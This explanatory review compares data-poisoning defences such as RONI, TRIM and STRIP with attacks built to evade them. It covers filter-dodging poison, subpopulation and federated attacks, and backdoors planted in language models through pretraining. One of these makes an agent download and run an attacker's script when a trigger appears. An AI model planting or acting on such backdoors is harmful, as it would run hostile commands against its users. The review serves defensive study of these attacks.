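- The L2 filter measures an example's distance from the average of its class.
- The slab filter measures the same distance, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.
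- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training example.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions in which the data varies most and measures how much of the example lies outside them.
- The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data and measures how badly it fits the example.

The loss filter is the defence most similar to TRIM, but it fits the model and discards examples only once, while TRIM repeats both steps.

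The main tests used 4,137 Enron emails, to be classified as spam or legitimate, and 25,000 film reviews, to be classified as positive or negative. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and tried to get past all five filters at once. The attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean ones, or 124 in the email test. Each filter discarded more examples in total than the attacker had added. Even with whichever filter did best, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

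Koh and colleagues compared three attacks. The influence attack moves the poisoned examples step by step in whatever direction most increases the test error. The KKT and min-max attacks start from a "decoy", a model that makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits most of the training data. They then search for poisoned examples that make training produce a model close to the decoy.

| Attack | Error on Enron emails | Error if the attacker doesn't know the test emails | Time to reach 17% error |
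|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 17,000 seconds |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 1,700 seconds |

The attacks were less effective on two image data sets. Koh and colleagues suspect that the text data is easier to attack because it has more features and because a linear model separates its classes less cleanly, but they leave the question open.

### How poison steers a filter

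An attacker can make strange examples look normal by putting them close together. The nearest-neighbour filter discards a single poisoned email that is far from all the genuine ones. But if the attacker sends six nearly identical copies, each has five neighbours at almost no distance, so all six look more ordinary than most genuine mail. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

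Grouping poisoned examples also helps them evade the SVD and loss filters. If enough of them lie in the same unusual direction, the SVD filter treats it as one of the main directions of the data. Fitting one member of a tight group also fits the others, so it reduces the total training loss more than fitting one stray example would. Training therefore moves the model towards the group, and the group's loss falls, which makes the group harder for the loss filter to detect. The same masking made a clean point look worst in the earlier regression example. When Koh and colleagues removed the grouping from the influence attack, the loss and SVD filters held the error on Enron to 11%.

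Grouping poisoned examples need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of two-class linear classifier, an attacker can reproduce the effect of any set of poisoned examples with just two distinct ones, one in each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed.

Filters based on averages are harder to shift with a small amount of poison. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean examples and the filter accepts anything within 10 units of the class average. If the attacker adds 30 examples at the limit, all on the same side, the average moves by only 0.29 units. Adding 300 moves it by 2.3 units, and the attacker can then place the poison further out. Likewise, in the email experiments, an attack that allowed for the moving limits did only a few percentage points more damage than one that treated them as fixed. On a task with two handwritten digits and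 ten times as much poison, the attack that treated the limits as fixed raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while the one that allowed for their movement raised it by 7.5. An earlier attack designed to move the class averages had added 39 points on the same task.

To get past the loss filter, the attacker chooses only poison that the decoy fits well. If training ends near the decoy, the poison has a low loss and the filter keeps it. Against this filter, the min-max attack reached an error of almost 24% with a decoy, but only 10.0% without one.

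Koh and colleagues didn't test TRIM. Its repeated fitting might not help much, because if the first fit were near the decoy, the poison would have low losses and TRIM would keep it and refit to it. But the attack depends on the attacker predicting which model the defender will train. When the defender used a different loss function, or stopped after one pass through the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, while the other filters still failed. An attacker who is unsure of the training method can choose poison with an even lower loss, though it would probably do less damage.

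Grouping can't influence RONI in the same way, because RONI tests each candidate against a trusted sample. Koh and colleagues discuss RONI but don't test it. It might have done well here, since 124 poisoned emails caused about 215 extra mistakes on 1,035 test emails, and RONI was built to find examples that do so much harm. Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that data alone, but they leave open whether a small trusted sample is enough to stop an attacker without also rejecting genuine but unfamiliar examples.

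Hong and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't depend on finding the poison. They tested a training method that limits how far any one example can move the model and adds random noise to each step. It halved the damage from random label flipping but did little against a strong availability attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, from the same line of work as the min-max attack.

### Damage to one group

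Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea, who had helped design TRIM, later tested it against a subpopulation attack, which harms just one group of similar inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who picks the group and adds more examples of it with the wrong label. The attacker has data like the training set but not the training set itself or the model's parameters.

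In one test, a neural network learned to classify gender from 7,000 photographs of faces. Adding 29 poisoned photographs, a poisoning rate of 0.4%, raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points. Attacks on the five worst-hit groups in this test also lowered accuracy on everyone else by an average of 2.9 points. An attack on a model that predicts income targeted Black women whose education ended with high school, and lowered the model's accuracy for them from 91.4% to 76.7%.

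Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, SEVER and two filters designed for backdoors, but not RONI. They extended TRIM to classifiers by ranking the examples by classification loss, and they gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four groups of faces lost when the attacker added two poisoned photographs for every genuine one in the group:

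| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| Average | 33 | 12 | 18 |

TRIM did better than SEVER on average, but its results varied much more. It completely protected the first group but did not protect the fourth. The slight worsening in the fourth group means little, because each group has only about 60 test photographs (6,054 across 100 groups), so two percentage points is roughly one photograph. When the attacker added only as many poisoned photographs as the group had genuine ones, the average loss was 19 points without a defence, 14 with TRIM and 9 with SEVER. On film reviews, TRIM did not protect one version of a language model and reduced the damage by only about 8 points in another, where the worst-hit group had lost 51.

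TRIM can make matters worse when poisoned points outnumber clean ones in one group, even if most of the whole data set is clean. In a small simulation, the clean data consists of three groups of 20 points, and the attacker adds 30 mislabelled points to one of them. Clean points outnumber poisoned ones by 60 to 30 overall, as TRIM requires, but in the attacked group there are 30 poisoned points and only 20 clean ones. The model therefore learns the wrong label for that group, its 20 clean points have the highest losses, and TRIM discards them.

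Jagielski and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, no algorithm can stop this attack. They assume that the model gives every member of a group the same label, based only on the training labels in that group. If the attacker copies the smallest group with its labels reversed, the group has equal numbers of both labels, and no algorithm can tell which are genuine. With 1,000 training examples and a smallest group that makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned examples are sufficient over 99% of the time. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, and none of the attacks reduced a group's accuracy to zero.

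The proof doesn't cover defenders who bring in outside information. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse and carefully labelled validation set, which RONI would also need. A random validation set of 50 examples has about a 60% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. RONI would then miss any harm to that group, just as it misses the harm from a focused attack.

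The two backdoor filters did poorly, even when they found the poison. Activation clustering caught every poisoned photograph in an attack on the face data, but it also discarded many clean ones, removing 25.7% of the training set in total. The group's loss of accuracy fell only from 22 points to 19. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison, and the loss rose to 29 points. STRIP would have nothing to detect in this attack, because the affected inputs are ordinary photographs without a trigger.

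### When participants send models instead of examples

In federated learning, a central server combines the participants' models (local models) into a global one and sends it back for the next round. The server never receives the training examples, so it can't run RONI or TRIM in their original forms.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied attackers who control some of the devices in federated learning and alter the models those devices send. Altering the models did far more damage than poisoning the data on the devices. For one comparison, generating 240 poisoned examples took ten days on a graphics processor, and the examples raised the error by at most two percentage points under three robust rules for combining models.

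The rules were:

- Krum uses the one local model that is most similar to its neighbours.
- Trimmed mean takes each parameter separately, drops the highest and lowest values, and averages the rest.
- Median uses the middle value of each parameter.

Fang and colleagues then adapted RONI and TRIM to reject suspicious local models before the server applies one of these rules. In error-rate-based rejection (ERR), the version of RONI, the server combines all m local models and then combines them again without model i. The impact of model i is

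$$I_i=E\big(\mathcal{A}(w_1,\dots,w_m)\big)-E\big(\mathcal{A}(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},w_{i+1},\dots,w_m)\big)$$

where w_i is the i-th local model, 𝒜 is the rule for combining them, and E is the error rate on a validation set. The server rejects the c models with the largest impact, where c is the greatest number of devices that the attacker could control. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR), the version of TRIM, does the same with the validation loss in place of the error rate.

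Although LFR is based on TRIM, it works more like RONI. It needs trusted data, which TRIM doesn't, and uses loss to measure how much each contribution harms performance on that data. RONI follows the same procedure but doesn't use loss. A good result for LFR therefore isn't evidence that TRIM's alternating steps would work here.

The tests used handwritten digits, a linear classifier, 100 devices, of which the attacker controlled 20, and 100 validation examples. The table shows the error rate of the global model. The attacker designs each attack against a particular rule, which may not be the one the server uses:

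| Rule the server uses | Attack designed against | No attack | Attack, no rejection | ERR | LFR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

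LFR completely undid the attack designed against trimmed mean, whether the server used trimmed mean or median. ERR hardly helped with trimmed mean and made the result worse with median, probably because one model among 100 rarely changes the answer to any of 100 validation examples, so most of the error-rate impacts are zero or close to it. The loss also changes when the model's confidence shifts slightly. RONI counts mistakes on a small validation set too, so it might catch more poison if it used the loss instead.

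Neither method did much to stop the attack on Krum. Fang and colleagues don't explain why, but testing the models one at a time probably contributes. The compromised devices send very similar models. If the server leaves one out, Krum can choose another that is almost the same, so the global model barely changes and each compromised model appears harmless. Near-identical poisoned examples can get past RONI in the same way.

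When the server used trimmed mean or median against an attack designed for Krum, both methods increased the error. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest models. With no attack, rejecting 20 honest models left the error unchanged in every case, but Fang and colleagues warn that the global model may adapt more slowly to new data if the server rejects the devices that have it.

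### A test from 2026

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tests trimming on a newer task, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. The attacker reverses some of the labels. The paper compares four existing robust versions of DPO with methods named TRIM and SOFT_TRIM, each tested with and without regularisation. Its score measures how far the trained model departs from one trained on clean data, so lower is better.

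In one case, TRIM removed every reversed pair, and the only remaining harm came from the clean information it had also discarded. But under one targeted attack, TRIM scored 0.335, which was worse than ordinary DPO. Adding regularisation improved TRIM's score to 0.118, but regularised DPO scored 0.130 without removing any pairs, so regularisation probably accounts for most of the improvement.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation could also make their loss filter more effective. With the L2 filter, however, it increased the error because the classifier became less able to fit both the poisoned and the clean data. Regularisation is therefore not a safe defence by itself.

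### What the attacker and the defender knew

These studies don't give a ranking of the defences, partly because they gave different advantages to each side:

| Study | Defence tested | Did the attacker plan for it? | What the defender knew or had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, on regression | RONI and TRIM | No | The exact number of poisoned points, for TRIM |
| Suciu and colleagues | RONI and target-aware RONI | Yes, for RONI | The target, for target-aware RONI |
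| Koh and colleagues | A loss filter similar to TRIM | Yes | No trusted data; a fixed 5% to discard |
| Jagielski and colleagues, on groups | TRIM | No | The exact number of poisoned examples |
| Fang and colleagues | ERR and LFR | Only for the combining rule | The greatest number of compromised devices; 100 trusted examples |

An attack fixed in advance can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Koh and colleagues found that their filters defeated all the existing attacks they tried, none of which was designed to account for the filters. The 2018 regression attacks were not designed to account for trimming either, even though Jagielski and colleagues describe the poisoned points as inliers that resemble the training data.

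For the same reason, Fang and colleagues' results probably overstate how well LFR works. The attacker tried to get past trimmed mean but did not account for a second check on validation loss. An adaptive attacker might do less damage in each round to have a smaller effect on that loss.

Failures against an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence are more informative. TRIM failed to protect some groups even though the attacker hadn't planned for it and the defender knew exactly how much poison to remove. The 2026 test gives the defender the same advantage by setting TRIM to remove nothing when the data is clean. TRIM's perfect score on clean data therefore doesn't show how much harm a false alarm would do.

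Some of the tests favour the attacker. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see all the clean training data and the test set, which few attackers could. All three of their attacks weakened when only the test set was hidden from the attacker. The attacks on groups also weakened when the attacker didn't know what type of network the defender used, and the worst-hit group of CIFAR-10 photographs lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy instead of 74.

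The models were mostly small or simple. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which training reliably finds the best parameters, and they don't know whether their attacks would work as well on neural networks. Training a neural network from a different random start can produce a different model, which makes it harder for the attacker to predict the result.

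## Can the three be used on large language models?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers first pretrain it on a vast amount of text, much of it from the public web, so anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add to the pretraining data. The developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want.

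### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

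The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens:

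| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share, with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length. NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about 0.000004% of the data, but Souly and colleagues did not test any model close to that size.

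They found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

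All of these backdoors were fairly simple. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

A study from October 2026 tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole process. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script controlled by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was any file path containing the name of an AI company, which could occur in a user's own request. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as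 successful if at least one attempt included the malicious command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the more effective of their two designs gave these results:

| Model size (parameters) | Success with the file-path trigger | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack became more effective as the models grew, although every model was trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text. The experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for agents, because Hu and colleagues didn't increase the training data with model size. Their 0.1% poisoning rate is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still succeeded some of the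 time.

### Estimating harm without retraining

To use RONI on pretraining data, a defender would have to train models with and without each document. A pretraining set of 260 billion tokens would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. RONI trains on tiny samples when it filters spam, but that is little help here, because a language model trained on a few dozen documents can barely write a sentence.

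Influence functions offer an estimate based on a single trained model. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, they measure how an output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. If θ minimises the total training loss, removing example z changes an output f by approximately

$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how that loss changes with each parameter, and ∇f is the gradient of the output. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the total loss curves around θ.

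In the regression example with four clean points and a poisoned point at (4,0), the slope with all five points is 0.65. If the loss on each point is half its squared residual, H is 46 and the gradient for the poisoned point is 10.4. Dividing 10.4 by 46 gives an estimated change of 0.23, for a slope of 0.88. Refitting without the point gives a slope of exactly 1, so the estimated change is in the right direction but about a third too small, because one point out of five has a large effect on H. A single document among millions has far less effect, but neural networks introduce other errors because their loss has irregular curvature and training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

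For a model with 400 million parameters, H has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries, too many to store. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses an approximation called DataInf to look for poison in the data used to fine-tune summarisation models of this size:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect data.
2. Estimate each training example's influence on the loss for 1,000 clean validation documents, and average the results.
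3. Pass the examples with the highest scores to a second filter, which checks their meaning.

The influence calculation takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method relies on the poison contradicting the clean data, as a negative summary of a positive document does, because the model has to change its parameters a lot to fit such examples. The second filter is needed because an unusual but honest summary could also require a large change and so get a high influence score.

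Backdoors from pretraining are harder to find this way. A document that links a rare string to a strange response contradicts very little in the clean data, because the string hardly ever occurs there. Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining with 100 million poisoned tokens and 58.3% without them. If all those tokens together cause no measurable harm on clean tests, estimating the harm one document at a time is unlikely to expose them.

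*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that even poison that isn't a backdoor will have only a small effect on clean data. If the clean model has reached the minimum of its validation loss and the loss is smooth, a small shift in the parameters has no first-order effect on that loss. The loss then rises with the square of the poisoning rate, so a hundredth of the poison raises it by a ten-thousandth as much. The influence formula also gives zero for every document when f is the validation loss, because ∇f is zero at the minimum.

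Real pretraining usually stops before that point, so a first-order effect is possible. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, the increase in perplexity followed a power law whose exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They corrupted text at random, at higher rates than most backdoor studies use, so the law doesn't predict how well a trigger works.

An influence estimate is more useful when the defender knows which behaviour to trace. *IF-GUIDE* measures how much each training example affects the probability that a model completes a prompt in a particular way. It uses this to identify text that makes the model more toxic, then suppresses that text's effect during training. Developers can write toxic completions as test cases, but for a hidden backdoor they would need both the trigger and the harmful response, just as they need the target to use target-aware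 RONI. They may have the trigger and response after an incident, when influence estimates could help find the documents responsible.

### Disturbing a prompt

The tests of STRIP-ViTA on text classifiers used particular words as triggers. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* notes that a trigger can also be a whole sentence or a writing style. STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words, which would probably destroy a style and leave the backdoor inactive during the test.

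At each step, a generating model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, rather than to a short list of classes. The entropy of these probabilities depends heavily on the sentence so far. After "the United States of", even a clean model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, so low entropy at one step is weak evidence of a trigger.

STRIP flags inputs whose outputs have low entropy, but Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would produce outputs with high entropy. If a triggered model chose evenly among 200,000 tokens, the entropy would be 17.6 bits at every step. STRIP would pass these prompts and be more likely to flag clean prompts with predictable outputs.

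Comparing whole answers is a closer equivalent. The defender could disturb a prompt in several ways, generate an answer to each version, and flag the prompt if the answers have something unexpected in common. What they have in common depends on the backdoor:

| Backdoor | What the triggered answers share | Entropy of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Randomness | High |
| Switching to German | The language, but not the content | Ordinary |
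| Complying with harmful requests | Compliance, but not the content | Ordinary |
| Running the attacker's script | The same command | Low for the command, once it begins |

A defender who looked only for repeated words would miss the middle two. Detecting them requires comparing language or willingness to comply, so the defender has to guess in advance what kind of change the attacker wants.

The malicious command is the easiest case, because it stays the same when the rest of the request changes. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the rare string would still work after some changes to the request. Placing it at a random position gave a success rate of 12.5% in the largest model, close to the 10.5% when it was part of a block of text. With the other trigger, the defender would have to leave the file path in place, since replacing it would remove the trigger.

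But a successful attack doesn't have to work on every attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts. Even if the disturbance didn't weaken the trigger, the command would then appear at least twice across ten disturbed copies only about 19% of the time. The rare string's 10.5% success rate would require only a 0.35% chance per attempt.

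Answers to clean prompts can also agree. A model may refuse many versions of a dangerous request in nearly the same words, and an agent may use the same routine command to list files in different folders. Error rates for STRIP-style tests on generative models are hard to find, so it isn't clear how often such agreement would cause false alarms.

The test would also take a lot of computation. An image classifier makes one prediction for each disturbed copy, but a language model makes 500 predictions to write a 500-token answer. Ten copies would therefore add 5,000 predictions to the 500 for the real answer. The defender could compare only the first few tokens of each answer, but would then miss a backdoor that acts later, for example near the end of a computer program.

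### Filtering text by loss

A language model's loss on a document is the average surprise of its tokens:

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A defender could apply TRIM's idea by training a model, discarding the documents with the highest loss and training again. Trimming has helped some smaller neural networks, but on text it depends on the poison being hard to predict.

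The gibberish documents should be easy to catch. Suppose a quarter of a document is ordinary text with a loss of 4 bits per token, and the rest is random tokens at 17 bits. The average loss is 13.75 bits per token, far above that of ordinary prose. Learning the backdoor wouldn't lower this much, because a model can learn that random tokens follow the trigger without being able to predict which ones. The filter would still discard some legitimate material that is hard to predict, such as tables of numbers or text in a rare language.

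Fluent poison doesn't stand out in this way. Suppose a 500-token document switches from English to German after the trigger, and the first German token has a loss of 12 bits while all the others have 3. The average loss is 3.02 bits, compared with 3.00 if every token had a loss of 3. Looking for the highest loss on a single token would find the switch, but would also flag unusual names, misspellings and quotations.

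Hu and colleagues' more effective attack used fluent text. Their older-style poison imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the agent replies with the command. The newer kind states the rule linking the two in ordinary prose, for example in the description of a routine software change. Its documents vary in topic and style and don't need conversation formatting, which a filter could look for. In most of the tests, the backdoor also survived the clean fine-tuning much better, so an attacker who chose this poison to avoid a filter would usually get a stronger backdoor too.

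Low-loss poison may therefore be a good choice for the attacker even without a filter. There is little direct evidence on how well loss filtering works on pretraining text. In fine-tuning, trimming had mixed results in the 2026 test of preference training, even though each reversed pair, unlike a document of plain prose, contained a wrong label that could show up in the loss.

Choosing how much to discard is also difficult when poison is so rare. Removing the worst 5% of 260 billion tokens would discard 13 billion. Even if that included all 420,000 poisoned tokens, the defender would lose about 31,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one. If the defender instead set TRIM to remove exactly 250 of the 155 million documents, it could easily remove 250 unusual but clean ones and leave all the poison in the training data.

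The number of poisoned documents that survive filtering matters more than the share the filter catches. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. To leave only 100, a filter would have to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, but 90% of 1,000. An attacker who can publish more pages can therefore compensate for a fairly good filter.

Halder and colleagues' theory describes a related trade-off, for a method that limits the influence of extreme examples instead of removing them. Suppose it caps each example's contribution at τ. A low cap distorts what the model learns from rare but genuine examples, by an amount proportional to τ^(−β). A high cap gives the poison more influence, proportional to ετ^γ, where ε is the poisoning rate. The numbers β and γ depend on the data and the attack. Choosing τ to balance the two effects makes the damage proportional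 to

$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

If β and γ are both 1, cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a hundredth, instead of the ten-thousandth that the smooth theory predicts. The poison does relatively more harm at low rates because the cap can't block it without losing genuine information from rare examples. Language has many rare examples, including obscure names and facts that appear on only a few pages.

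The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) doubts that traditional outlier detection can handle data sets of this size. It suggests training a neural network to recognise normal text, flagging examples it can't easily reconstruct, and giving suspicious examples less weight. This may work better on large data sets, but poisoned documents written to resemble ordinary text should also be easy to reconstruct.

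### What official guidance recommends

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy lists RONI and trimming as defences against availability attacks. It expands RONI as "Region of Non-Interest", although Nelson and colleagues called it Reject On Negative Impact. It mentions "a trimmed loss function" as a form of robust training and cites the paper that introduced TRIM. Its discussion of backdoor defences leaves out STRIP. NIST writes that most of the backdoor defences it does cover "have been designed against computer vision classifiers".

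For generative models, NIST recommends much the same defences against poisoning as for other models, but warns that "detecting poisoned data within a large training corpus may be very difficult". It adds that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments the share was relatively small. More specifically, it advises data publishers to provide cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that developers can check whether the data has changed since publication. This protects against someone who buys an expired web domain and replaces its pages, but not against poison that was already there when the publisher made the hash. For models that may already contain a backdoor, NIST mentions proposals to detect triggers during use, as STRIP does, and advises developers to design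 applications on the assumption that the model can't be trusted.

In *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends RONI and target-aware RONI for cleaning training data, TRIM for making a model more resilient, and STRIP for checking a model after evaluation and before release. At that stage, though, a defender usually has only clean inputs, and STRIP can't reveal a backdoor if no input carries the trigger. It could screen the stored training examples instead, but ENISA warns that STRIP may have "a huge runtime overhead" and be infeasible for large data sets.

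ENISA also suggests enlarging the training set to dilute the poison, but notes that this is aimed more at attacks on general performance than at backdoors. Souly and colleagues' results support that caution, since 250 documents still planted a backdoor when there was 20 times as much clean text. In its summary, ENISA describes the security measures specific to machine learning as "not validated in depth, nor standardised in how they should be implemented", and calls for benchmarks of how well they work.
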